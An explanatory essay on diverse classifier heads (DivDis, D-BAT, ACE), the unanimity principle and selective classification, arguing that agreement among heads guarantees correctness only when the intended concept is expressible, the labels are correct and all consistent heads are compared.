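# When diverse classifier heads agree and are all wrong

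## What are diverse classifier heads, and what is their agreement taken to show?

Diverse classifier heads are small classifiers attached to one shared neural network. They are trained to fit the same labelled examples and to give different answers on new inputs. Several rules can often fit the same labels, and an ordinary classifier learns one of them without revealing that there were others. Researchers build diverse heads to find out how much the labels leave undetermined. If heads that all fit the labels disagree about a new picture, that suggests the labels don't determine the answer. Agreement is taken to show that the labels do determine the answer, and that the shared answer is the one the designers wanted. That inference is correct only under some conditions, and the agreement looks the same whether or not they are met.

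### Two rules, one set of labels

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In the labelled training pictures, called the *source data*, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The classifier is then used on new, unlabelled pictures, called the *target data*, some of which show cows on beaches or camels in meadows.

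The designers want the classifier to label every possible picture by the animal in it. This rule is the *intended concept*, written C. But a second rule, "grass means cow, sand means camel", also gives the right label on every source picture. When two concepts match on all the source data, they are in *complete correlation*. These two rules give different labels to a cow standing on sand. This is *concept ambiguity*, where different concepts fit the source labels but differ on target inputs.

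The problem also occurs in real data. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to spot the drain and then do badly on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

The search for ambiguity starts with a shared network that turns each picture x into a list of numbers, φ(x), called the *shared features*. A *head* is a small classifier that takes only φ(x) as input and returns a prediction. The *head class* is the set of functions a head can represent. In Lee and colleagues' method, the heads share every weight except those of the last layer, so the head class is the set of linear classifiers on φ(x). A concept is *expressible* if some head in the class can reproduce it from φ(x). A *consistent head* predicts every source label correctly. A *diverse ensemble* is a set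 of heads that training has fitted to the source labels and pushed to predict differently on target data.

Simply training several networks from different random starts tends to give networks that learn the same easy rule. Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, using a version where bird type and background match completely in the source data. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. This accuracy was 36.0% with two independently trained models and a few target labels to pick the better one, compared with 82.4% with two heads trained to differ.

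### Three ways to push heads apart

Three methods of this kind recur in what follows: DivDis, which is Lee and colleagues' method, D-BAT and ACE. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, put the first two into one common form, and ACE with two heads fits it as well. For heads h₁, h₂ and so on, training minimises

total loss = Σ Fit(hᵢ) + λ · Σ Agree(hᵢ, hⱼ)

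where the first sum runs over heads and the second over pairs of heads. Fit is the usual classification loss on the source labels. Agree needs no labels: it compares the two heads' predictions on target data and charges a penalty for the wrong kind of similarity. The number λ sets how much the second part weighs against the first. The methods differ in what they use for Agree.

**DivDis** uses mutual information, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

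Agree(h₁, h₂) = Σ P(a, b) · log [ P(a, b) / (P₁(a) · P₂(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of labels. P(a, b) is the share of target data that the first head labels a and the second labels b. P₁(a) and P₂(b) are the corresponding shares for each head alone. For example, a target sample might have equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four label pairs has a share of ¼, every logarithm is log 1, and the penalty is zero. If both heads classify by animal, the penalty is log 2, about 0.69.

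The penalty is also 0.69 if the second head always gives the opposite of the first. Lee and colleagues chose the measure partly because it penalizes this case, in which the second head relies on the same features as the first and adds nothing. A head could also bring the penalty to zero by giving every target picture the same label. An optional term guards against that by keeping each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected one.

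**D-BAT**, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, scores target inputs one at a time. Write p₁(0|x) for the probability that the first model gives to class 0 on input x, and so on. Then

Agree at x = −log [ p₁(0|x) · p₂(1|x) + p₁(1|x) · p₂(0|x) ]

The bracket is the probability that the two models differ if each draws its label independently. When both put 90% on the same class, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. When they put 90% on opposite classes, the penalty falls to 0.20. The first model is trained normally, and the second is then trained to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the first on target data. A model trained in this second way is a *critic* of the first. D-BAT's models are whole networks that share no features, so they are "heads" only in a loose sense.

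Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in the source data, the first model has learned colour, and colour and shape conflict on every item in the target data. A second model that minimises the loss then follows shape. The proof depends on the target data containing these conflicting items.

**ACE**, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, comes from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It applies pressure only to selected inputs. For every target picture it computes p₁(0|x) · p₂(1|x), the probability that the first head gives 0 and the second gives 1, and it keeps the k pictures with the highest values. Call that set T₀₁. It does the same for the reverse split and gets T₁₀. On those pictures it treats the split as if it were the truth:

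Agree = (1/k) · Σ over T₀₁ of [ −log p₁(0|x) − log p₂(1|x) ] + (1/k) · Σ over T₁₀ of [ −log p₁(1|x) − log p₂(0|x) ]

The loss makes the heads disagree more confidently on the target pictures where they already disagree most, and it ignores the rest. The designer sets k through a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of target inputs on which the competing concepts differ. With 1,000 target pictures and a lower bound of 10%, split evenly between the two sets, k is 50. In practice, training selects the pictures anew in each batch and raises the bound gradually from zero.

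These choices are also guesses about the target data. Daniels and colleagues work out when the true pair of concepts would earn the lowest possible penalty. For DivDis, the two concepts must be statistically independent on the target data, so with evenly balanced labels they differ on half of it. For D-BAT, they must differ on all of it. ACE needs only a lower bound that does not exceed the real rate. When these conditions don't hold, the penalty pushes the heads away from the true concepts. Pagliardini and colleagues object to mutual information because it treats two exactly opposed models as having no diversity. Their objection holds on a target sample made up only of cows on sand and camels on grass, where the animal rule and the background rule are exact opposites. But on an even mix of all four kinds of picture, their own term penalises two correct heads for both labelling a cow on grass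 "cow". Benoit and colleagues measured accuracy losses of up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from the mix that suits a method.

Some agreement between heads is expected even when training succeeds. On balanced data, two perfect DivDis heads still agree on half the target sample. Two perfect ACE heads may agree on everything outside the selected sets.

### Choosing one head

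Training produces several heads that all fit the source labels, so a second stage needs outside information to choose between them. In the version Lee and colleagues prefer, this stage gets true labels for the few target inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keeps the head with the most correct answers. For example, labeling one image of a cow on sand can distinguish a head that uses the animal from one that uses the background. They used 16 labels as standard, but one was enough in a test on paired images.

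Lee and colleagues also consider labelling target inputs at random. This takes more labels than labelling only the inputs where the heads disagree, because when two heads agree, both are right or both are wrong, and the label can't help choose between them. They call such inputs "unambiguous datapoints", which is accurate for the purpose of choosing between heads. But a mistake the heads share would be on an input where they agree, so labelling only disputed inputs would miss it. Getting true labels for a random sample, agreed inputs included, is an *audit*, and it can find such mistakes.

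A third option needs no target labels. A person uses a visualisation tool to see which part of the picture each head relies on, then picks the head that relies on the animal.

For random labels, Lee and colleagues give a bound on how many suffice. With N heads, an acceptable failure probability δ, and a gap Δ between the error rates of the best head and the runner-up on target data, the number is

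m = 2 · (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

For two heads, a 5% chance of failure and a gap of 50 percentage points, the formula gives about 35 labels. It uses the gap between the heads' error rates but not the error rate of the best head, so heads that err on 0% and 50% of target inputs need as many labels as heads that err on 40% and 90%. The guarantee covers only finding the best head in the set, which may still be poor.

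### Agreement under pressure to differ

One reason heads may agree, even though training pushes them to differ, is that no permitted alternative fits the source labels. Suppose the source data had included some cows on sand, correctly labelled. A head that classified by background would get those wrong, and the Fit term would penalise it. If only an animal classifier in the head class fitted the labels, every head would end up as one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their heads will not be diverse where only one function can reach a low training loss.

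"Only one function" has to mean one among the functions that the heads can become. Go back to the original source data, with no cows on sand, and suppose that φ(x) records the colour of the ground and has dropped everything about the animal. Again only one rule fits the labels, again the heads agree, and now all of them call a cow on a beach a camel. From the outside the two situations are hard to tell apart. (A very large λ can break the agreement in either one, by making heads give up accuracy on the source labels in order to differ.)

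Heads can also disagree on some inputs and still be wrong together on others. A head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background disagree on a cow on sand and agree on a cow on grass, where both are right. But suppose one head classifies by the colour of the ground (green or tan) and the other by its texture (blades or grains). They disagree on images with dry yellow grass, so the ensemble is diverse by any of the three measures, yet both label a cow on a beach "camel". Their disagreement on dry grass shows that training found more than one rule, but not that either rule uses the animal.

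Agreement on a single input supports a narrower claim than agreement over a whole target sample. When the heads agree on one picture, the claim is that the labels determine the answer for that picture, so the system can act on it without asking anyone. When they agree on every picture in the sample, the claim is that only one concept fits the labels. Even this claim is limited to the sample, because Lee and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent when they give the same predictions on every item of the target dataset. Such functions can still differ on a new picture. For example, the animal rule and the background rule would look like one concept in a sample with no cows on sand.

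Agreement across the whole sample is in one respect weaker evidence than agreement on only part of it. Disagreement on some examples shows that the training pressure to differ worked. If the heads never disagree, that pressure may have had no effect because the labels allow no alternative, because the features or the head class can't express one, or because the training run failed to find one that existed.

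### No disagreement, so no ambiguity

When all the heads fit the source labels and still agree on target data, even though training pushed them to differ there, their agreement is taken to show two things: first, that no other concept fits the labels, and second, that the concept they share is therefore the intended one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the heads will not diverge if only one function fits. The first step relies on the converse, that only one function fits if the heads do not diverge, and this needs extra premises.

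Practical uses rely on the assumption that agreement is a sign of correctness. Pagliardini and colleagues average their models so that the combined prediction is uncertain where the models disagree and confident where they confidently agree. Similarly, a system that asks for human help only when its candidate rules conflict will not ask when they agree.

The idea began with that last use. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from an old fable about a network trained to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned the weather instead. A person looking at the photographs might have noticed that the labels could mean several things and asked which was meant. Yudkowsky wanted a system that does the same, which he distinguished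 from ordinary querying near the edge of a category. A system that had already learned brightness would show the user fields of pixels of medium brightness, the user would answer "not tanks", and the system would only refine its concept of brightness. One suggestion on the page is to blank out the concept already learned and see whether training can find a different one, which is close to what D-BAT's second model does.

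Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed "inductive ambiguity identification" as one of eight research problems, crediting the name to Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. They connected it to active learning, in which a program keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and asks for labels that would rule some out, so ambiguity remains while more than one hypothesis fits. They wrote that a classifier that tracks its own uncertainty will detect the tank problem if it has a variable for the relevance of light levels, but "the trick is having the right variables". A 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, described a scheme in which an input counts as ambiguous when models that have done well so far disagree about it. One of the main problems it listed was that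 the scheme assumes the true model is among those under consideration.

Stuart Armstrong came to a similar idea by a different route. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes *model splintering*, in which the features behind a goal break down as the world or one's picture of it changes, and *concept extrapolation*, the work of carrying the concept across that break. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the latter as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. There may be one natural extension or several. Armstrong gives the example of a picture of two handwritten digits, one above the other, labelled "zero" when both are zeros and "one" when both are ones. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but each curve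 of each digit could also serve as a feature. Only the unlabelled pictures show which of these features can appear without the others, so what counts as an ambiguity depends on the target data from the outset.

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong was working on this idea, turned it into a benchmark of face pictures with a word written across each one. In the labelled set, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every other face "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce both an expression classifier and a text classifier, and a person then chooses between them by answering one question. Armstrong also co-authored ACE, which belongs to the same line of work.

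ACE's formal problem stipulates that the intended concept is among those the heads are supposed to learn. Daniels and colleagues begin with a list of human concepts C₁, C₂ and so on, all completely correlated on the source data, and let C₁ be the intended concept. The goal is to learn one classifier for each concept on the list. The other two methods assume something similar. Lee and colleagues place the function they are looking for among those that fit the source data, and Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some available model is optimal on both source and target data. If one of the heads reproduces the intended concept, unanimous heads must be right, but nothing in the training objective guarantees that one will.

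ACE's problem is also defined so that the listed concepts differ on some of the target data, which excludes a finding of "no ambiguity". Daniels and colleagues offer only an indirect test, which is to retrain with different lower bounds on the mix rate and look for the point at which the loss on held-out data worsens. This gave a very strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on realistic images. If even a tiny bound worsened the loss, that would suggest only that those particular heads could find nothing to disagree about.

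As Benoit and colleagues point out, the second stage can choose only from the hypotheses that the first stage found, and those depend on details such as the network's architecture and pretraining. In one of Lee and colleagues' own tests, the first stage missed a hypothesis. They built each image from four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a car or truck. In the source data, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They trained four heads and then checked, for each kind of picture, how well the best head followed it. The best heads scored 99.4% for the handwritten digits, 75.1% for the house numbers, 66.1% for the clothing and 53.4% for the vehicles, where guessing gives 50% and the paper's upper bound for vehicles was 68.7%. If the vehicle had been the intended concept, choosing among those four heads would not have recovered it, however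 many labels were used.

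## When does agreement guarantee the right answer?

Agreement guarantees the right answer to an input when every possible head that fits the source labels gives the same answer and one of those heads is the intended concept. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) turns this into a rule called the *unanimity principle*. The system answers only if every model that fits the training data gives the same answer, and otherwise returns "don't know". The paper's motivating example is a user who asks how many painkillers to take, where no answer is better than a wrong one.

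### The proof and its premises

Let V be the set of all consistent heads in the head class. Suppose the head class contains C, and the source labels are the ones C gives. Then C fits the source labels, so C is in V. If every head in V gives the answer y on a new input x, C gives y too, and y is correct.

The proof has three premises:

1. The intended concept is expressible.
2. The source labels are correct.
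3. The heads being compared are all the consistent heads there are.

If C is expressible and the labels are correct, then C is in V. Because the comparison covers every head in V, C must also give the shared answer; an incomplete comparison might have left C unchecked. If the shared features no longer carry information about the animal, or no permitted head can use that information, C is not in V and the proof doesn't apply.

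A single wrong label can also remove C. Suppose someone labelled one source picture of a camel on sand "cow". The animal rule gets that example wrong, so it drops out of V. Every head left in V reproduces the mistake, and nothing guarantees what those heads do elsewhere.

If the designers can limit the number of errors the true model makes on the training data, they can still guarantee that a unanimous answer is correct. Khani and colleagues keep every model that makes at most that many errors, so the true model stays in the set. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for classifiers whose error rate on the training sample is below a chosen tolerance. Allowing more errors makes the set larger, so its models agree on fewer inputs. If the designers set the limit too low, the true model may again be outside the set.

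For a single input x, the proof requires only that some consistent head gives the right answer on x, even if that head differs from C on other inputs. This is a weaker condition than full expressibility. So when all the heads in V agree on x, they are wrong only if no consistent head gets x right.

Balcan and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if the training and test inputs come from regions that don't overlap, where many earlier bounds become useless. This matters for diverse heads because their target data may look quite different from the source data.

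### Working out "area of Ohio"

Khani and colleagues applied the principle to translating English phrases into database queries. In their simplest version, each word contributes zero or more *predicates*, the symbols that make up a query, and the order of the words doesn't matter. The system sees three phrases with their predicates:

- "cities in Iowa" gives city, IA
- "cities in Ohio" gives city, OH
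- "area of Iowa" gives area, IA

Nobody tells the system which word contributes which predicate. Exactly four assignments fit all three examples. In all four, "Ohio" contributes OH and "Iowa" contributes IA, but the predicate *area* can come from either "area" or "of", and *city* from either "cities" or "in".

| Source of *area* | Source of *city* | "area of Ohio" | "cities of Ohio" |
|---|---|---|---|
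| "area" | "cities" | area, OH | city, OH |
| "area" | "in" | area, OH | OH |
| "of" | "cities" | area, OH | area, city, OH |
| "of" | "in" | area, OH | area, OH |

All four agree on "area of Ohio", so the system answers. They give four different outputs on "cities of Ohio", so the system returns "don't know".

The answer for "area of Ohio" also follows by adding and subtracting phrases:

area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa

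On the left of each training example, "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel, leaving "area", "of" and "Ohio". Doing the same to the predicates leaves *area* and *OH*.

### Why a few trained heads are not enough

Four assignments are easy to list. Linear heads on φ(x) form a continuum, and a diverse ensemble contains only a handful of them.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose φ(x) consists of two numbers, a and b, where a is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A linear head computes u·a + v·b and predicts "cow" if the result is positive. The source data has only cows on grass (+1, +1) and camels on sand (−1, −1), so every head with u + v > 0 is consistent with it.

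A head with weights (u, v) gives a cow on sand the score u − v. Two heads with weights (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6) both fit every source label, but they score the cow on sand −0.8 and −0.2, so both predict "camel". The animal rule, with weights (1, 0), is also in the head class and fits every source label. The two heads are both wrong even though the labels are correct and the class contains the intended rule, because they are only two of the heads that fit the labels.

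Training heads to differ would probably find a dissenting head in an example this small. But this training is still a search that can miss something, as it did with the vehicles in Lee and colleagues' four-picture test.

### When two models are enough

In one special case, comparing two models is as good as comparing all of them. Khani and colleagues get there by allowing each word to contribute any non-negative amount of a predicate, including fractions. Write the word counts of the training phrases as the rows of a matrix S, and their predicate counts as the rows of T. A model is a matrix M that lists how much of each predicate each word contributes. The consistent models are those with

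S M = T

and the output for a new phrase x is xM.

These models form a d-dimensional convex set. The method picks one model M₁ inside the set and draws a second, M₂, at random from a small d-dimensional ball around M₁ that lies within the set. If some consistent models disagree about x, the models that give x the same output as M₁ form a slice of lower dimension, like a line across a disc, and M₂ lands on that slice with probability zero. So, with probability 1, if M₁ and M₂ give the same output for x, all the consistent models do.

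The ball from which the models are randomly drawn must extend in every direction in which the consistent models can vary. Two models from the same training procedure may not be spread out that way.

Even properly random heads wouldn't give this guarantee for cows and camels. Khani and colleagues' training outputs are equations that fix each output exactly, whereas a class label gives only an inequality, since the score just has to be on the right side of zero. In the two-number example, half of the directions a consistent head can take result in "cow" for a cow on sand, and half result in "camel". Two heads drawn at random would agree half the time, and ten would all agree about once in 500 draws. But the even split is specific to this small example. If only one consistent head in a million got the cow on sand right, ten random heads would almost certainly agree on the wrong answer.

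Khani and colleagues simplify further by allowing negative contributions too. All consistent models then agree on x exactly when x is a linear combination of the training inputs. One direction takes a line. If x = αS for some row of weights α, then

xM = αSM = αT

and the right-hand side is the same for every consistent M. In the other direction, if x is not such a combination, it is possible to change M so that every training output stays the same and the output for x does not. "Area of Ohio" passes, with weights 1, −1 and 1. "Cities of Ohio" fails, because "of" appears in the training phrases only alongside "area".

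Each of these simplifications admits more models and removes none. The true model stays in the set, so the answers are still correct, but there are fewer of them. For example, all four whole-number assignments give OH for the word "Ohio" on its own. If negative contributions are allowed, "Ohio" can contribute something extra that "cities" cancels, so the output for "Ohio" alone is no longer determined. In general, a larger class is more likely to contain the intended concept, but its members are less likely to agree.

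### Results on geography questions

Khani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that they built to satisfy the premises. Every answer was correct, even when they corrupted some training outputs and set how many changes the method should allow for. They also compared it with a single best-fitting model that abstained when its outputs were further than a set threshold from whole numbers. On some selections of training data, that model made mistakes at every threshold.

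They then used GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, such as which river runs through the most states. They trained on 600 questions and tested on the other 280. *Precision* is the share of given answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all questions that get a correct answer. The method recovered the predicates with 100% precision and 70% recall. For 84% of the questions whose predicates it recovered, those predicates fit together into a full query in only one way, which gave 59% recall on full logical forms. The best system at the time reached 91.1% for both precision and recall, so it answered far more questions, but without a guarantee that any given answer was correct.

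Khani and colleagues acknowledge that the premises did not hold on GeoQuery. Real questions are not sums of independent word meanings, because "largest" means longest when applied to a river and biggest when applied to a city. They therefore used pairs of neighbouring words in place of single words. They also merged two predicates and removed every example that the best-fitting linear model could not reproduce exactly. Precision was nevertheless 100% at every training size they tried.

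This can happen because a unanimous answer is correct if at least one consistent model is right on that question. The larger class, which allows negative contributions, also helped because it fitted the data better. One predicate appears in every GeoQuery sentence except those with a proper noun, and a model can capture this only if proper nouns contribute a negative amount of that predicate. Still, 70% of 280 questions is about 196 answers, and zero errors in 196 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. The result is encouraging, but the data was prepared to suit the method, and the theorem doesn't account for the result.

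### The same theorem for classifiers

The idea is older than its use in translation. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) traces it to 1988 work by Rivest and Sloan, and Eastern Michigan University's course notes *Concept Learning* present it as a basic property of partly learned concepts. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) worked out the theory for *selective classification*, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Its "consistent selective strategy" answers only when every classifier in a chosen class that fits the training labels gives the same label. If the true rule is in that class and the labels are free of noise, every answer the strategy gives is correct.

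They also prove that no other strategy can answer more often and still avoid errors whichever rule is true. Where two consistent classifiers differ, either could be the true one, so any answer there could be wrong.

What remains is *coverage*, the share of inputs that get an answer. For a class of N classifiers and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

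coverage ≥ 1 − (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, at least 92.8% of inputs get an answer. This assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, but diverse heads are meant to work without that assumption. In an even mix of cows and camels on grass and sand, classifying by animal and classifying by ground give different answers on half the pictures. If the head class contains both rules, at most half the pictures can get a guaranteed answer.

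Coverage guarantees are weaker for infinite classes. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which the strategy never answers, however many examples it has. Coverage approaches 100% when the data comes from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, but their bound on the unanswered share involves (log m)^(d²) / m, where m is the number of examples and d is the number of features. With ten features the exponent is 100, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee any coverage for a data set of realistic size.

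For linear heads on fixed features, we can check unanimity exactly without an ensemble. El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the source data with the label "cow" and test whether any linear head fits all the data, then repeat the test with "camel". If both attempts succeed, consistent heads disagree and the system abstains. If only one succeeds, that label is the unanimous answer. Both succeed for the cow on sand in the example above, but only "cow" succeeds for a cow on grass.

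*Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* shows more generally that most questions about the set of consistent concepts can be answered directly from the training data, provided there is a tractable way to test whether any concept fits a given set of labels. This is difficult for neural networks, and in 2023 Balcan and colleagues still listed doing this efficiently for them as an open problem.

The exact test also shows that linear heads are rarely unanimous when there are many features. If there are no more source examples than features, and the points have no special alignment, a linear head can fit any labelling. Both attempts then succeed for every new input, so the system never answers.

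*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) avoids this by limiting how quickly a head's output may change across feature space. The *margin* of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. If a labelled image has a margin of 2, and the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, every permitted head must give the same label to any image less than 2 units away. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Khosravani used 512 features per image and labelled 200 of 10,000 test images. The permitted heads provably agreed on 81% of the images when the labelled ones were chosen to cover the feature space well, 75% when they were chosen at random, and 30% under another selection rule.

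These percentages measure agreement within the restricted class of heads, and Khosravani states that correctness requires further assumptions, such as the image classes being well separated in feature space. The method takes its margins and its limits on change from a head it has already trained, so the restricted class always contains that head but may not contain the intended concept. The restricted class also changes as labels are added. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, unanimity under the first selection rule fell from 78% to 61% of images when the number of labels rose tenfold. This could not happen in a fixed class, because new labels only remove heads, and removing heads can't create a disagreement.

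### Correct answers without an identified concept

When the three premises hold, unanimity on an input guarantees that the answer is correct, even though more than one concept may remain. All four assignments in the Ohio example give the right output for "area of Ohio", but three of them give the words the wrong meanings. A system could answer that question correctly every time without learning whether *area* comes from "area" or from "of". *Version Space Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Northeastern University, likewise notes that some unseen examples can be classified reliably before learning has settled on a single concept.

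Identifying the concept for all inputs takes much more evidence. In the linear version of the translation task, only one model remains when the training phrases are varied enough to determine each word's contribution. The Ohio example has six words and three phrases, so it would need at least three more phrases. Khani and colleagues call this case rare, and their guarantee doesn't depend on it.

Similarly, agreement on a whole target sample does not establish "no ambiguity". If the premises hold and the sample contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, unanimity guarantees that every answer is correct, but both the animal rule and the ground rule remain in V.

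If all consistent heads agree on 300 target inputs that were drawn at random and not used to choose the heads, then with 95% confidence they agree on at least 99% of inputs from the same source. This bound no longer applies if the mix of inputs changes. A system that can check all the consistent heads on each new input doesn't need the concept to be identified in advance. It can label the cow on grass, where the heads agree, and ask a person about the cow on sand, where they differ.

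## What happens when the shared features have lost the intended concept?

If two inputs have the same shared features but different true labels, every head gives both inputs the same answer and so gets one of them wrong. The proof is short. Suppose φ(x) = φ(x′) but C(x) ≠ C(x′). A head h receives only the features, so

h(φ(x)) = h(φ(x′))

and one answer can't equal both C(x) and C(x′).

The argument holds for any function h, including a deep network in place of a linear head, and for any number of heads, however hard training pushes them apart. Two heads can get different inputs wrong, since one may answer "cow" to both inputs and the other "camel" to both. But if the heads agree, they all get the same input wrong.

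The unanimity guarantee fails when the shared features have lost the intended concept C, because no head can then express C. Many heads may still fit every source label, since the source data might not include two inputs that have the same features but different labels under C.

### Shape, colour and texture

Suppose every input has a shape, a colour and a texture, each 0 or 1, and the intended concept is texture. The shared features keep shape and colour and drop texture. The source data contains only (0,0,0), with label 0, and (1,1,1), with label 1, so each attribute predicts the label perfectly. One head learns shape and the other learns colour.

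| Input (shape, colour, texture) | Shape head | Colour head | True label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | agree, right |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | agree, wrong |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | disagree |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | disagree |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | disagree |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | disagree |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | agree, wrong |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | agree, right |

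The heads agree on four inputs and are right on two of those, which is chance.

This ensemble is ideal by DivDis's standard, with a penalty of zero if the eight inputs are equally common. The heads disagree on half the target data, so a designer could reasonably conclude that training had found the ambiguity and that the half where they agree was safe.

True labels for the disputed inputs don't fix the ensemble either, because each head is right on only half of them. With labels for 16 randomly chosen disputed inputs, the higher-scoring head would get about 9.6 right on average, and the selection stage would keep it. A designer who also checked that head's score would at least have a warning that neither head had learned the intended concept.

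Now suppose the target contains only inputs whose shape and colour match. The heads always agree, but they are still right only half the time. Comparing more heads would not help, even if they included every function of these features that fits the source labels. Of the 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four combinations of shape and colour, four fit those labels: "shape", "colour", "both are 1" and "at least one is 1". All four give 0 when shape and colour are both 0, and 1 when both are 1, so they agree on every target input.

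The heads' accuracy of one half depends on the target mix. If texture matched shape and colour on 95% of these inputs, the same unanimous heads would be right 95% of the time, and if it never matched, they would always be wrong. The heads could give identical answers in all these cases.

### An error floor that more heads can't lower

Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Agent Screening*. In their setting, k AI agents screen items such as documents or paper submissions for a human assessor whose time is scarce. An item is relevant (Y = 1) if the assessor would accept it. Agents built on similar models tend to err together, so Chang and Zhang model them as sharing a representation Z of each item. Given Z, the agents' outputs O₁, …, Oₖ carry no further information about Y.

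This fits classifier heads closely. Z is φ(x), Y is the true label C(x), and each output is one head's prediction. The condition holds on new inputs because trained heads receive only φ(x).

A rule such as majority vote combines the outputs into one answer A. Write η(z) for the probability that Y = 1 when Z = z, and g(z) for the probability that A = 1 when Z = z. Part (a) of their Theorem 1 states that, for every number of agents and every rule,

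P(A ≠ Y) ≥ E[ min{ η(Z), 1 − η(Z) } ]

where E is the average over items. To prove it, fix a value z. A and Y are then independent, so A is right with probability

g·η + (1 − g)·(1 − η)

This is a weighted average of η and 1 − η, so it can't exceed the larger of them, and the error can't fall below the smaller. Averaging over z gives the theorem.

For example, suppose η is 0.9 on half the items and 0.5 on the other half. The floor is then ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.5 = 30%, however many agents there are. In the shape, colour and texture example, η is ½ for every combination of features when the eight inputs are equally common, so the floor is 50%. The floor is zero only when the representation determines the label.

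The floor is guaranteed only if the representation stays the same as agents are added. DivDis trains the shared network together with its heads, so adding a head could change the features, and a change that brought texture back would remove the floor. Adding heads to a frozen network can't change the features.

By part (b), the distribution of the outputs doesn't depend on η, but as η varies, the accuracy of A can take any value from E[min{g, 1 − g}] to E[max{g, 1 − g}]. A trained head always gives the same answer to the same features, so for an ensemble with a fixed voting rule, g is always 0 or 1 and the accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Therefore, no statistic of the outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, whether it is the agreement rate, the mutual information or the pattern of which heads agree with each other.

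Chang and Zhang apply this to the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates raters' error rates from their answers alone. Under suitable conditions, such methods recover how accurately each agent reports Z. Treating Z as the truth is a further assumption, which can't be tested from the outputs.

Part (b) allows η to be anything, but a classifier's designers have source labels. Those labels narrow the possible values of η only if the link between features and labels is the same in the target data. In the example, every source input with shape 0 and colour 0 has label 0, but half of the matching target inputs have label 1. A designer who assumed that the link carried over would have ruled out the true situation. Checking this assumption requires target labels, so Chang and Zhang recommend audits.

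### How features lose a concept

The loss can happen before any network is involved. If the intended concept is whether a tomato is red or green, and the camera records only shades of grey, some red and green tomatoes will produce the same image. Chang and Zhang's theorem covers this case if Z is the whole input. The floor then applies to every classifier that uses those images, including one with no shared features, and only a different measurement can lower it.

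More often the input contains the concept, but pretraining gives it little weight. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for this in CLIP, a widely used image encoder that learned by matching pictures to captions. The researchers searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone, encodes differently. For each pair, they wrote a question about the visible difference and put it to language models that accept images. Most of the open-source models used CLIP to process images. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both images in a pair. All the models struggled, including GPT-4V.

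DINOv2 separates these images, so the images must contain the difference, and CLIP's features must have lost most of it. The features are similar but not identical, so a head could in principle pick up a small remaining difference.

*Same Space or Not* (2026) reports a more recent result with the same limitation. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four views of a space, one of which contradicts the others, for instance because an object has moved. The paper tests 17 pretrained encoders by picking the view whose features are least similar to the rest. This was right about 19 to 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The contradiction evidently has little effect on overall similarity, but the features may still contain information about it that a trained head could use.

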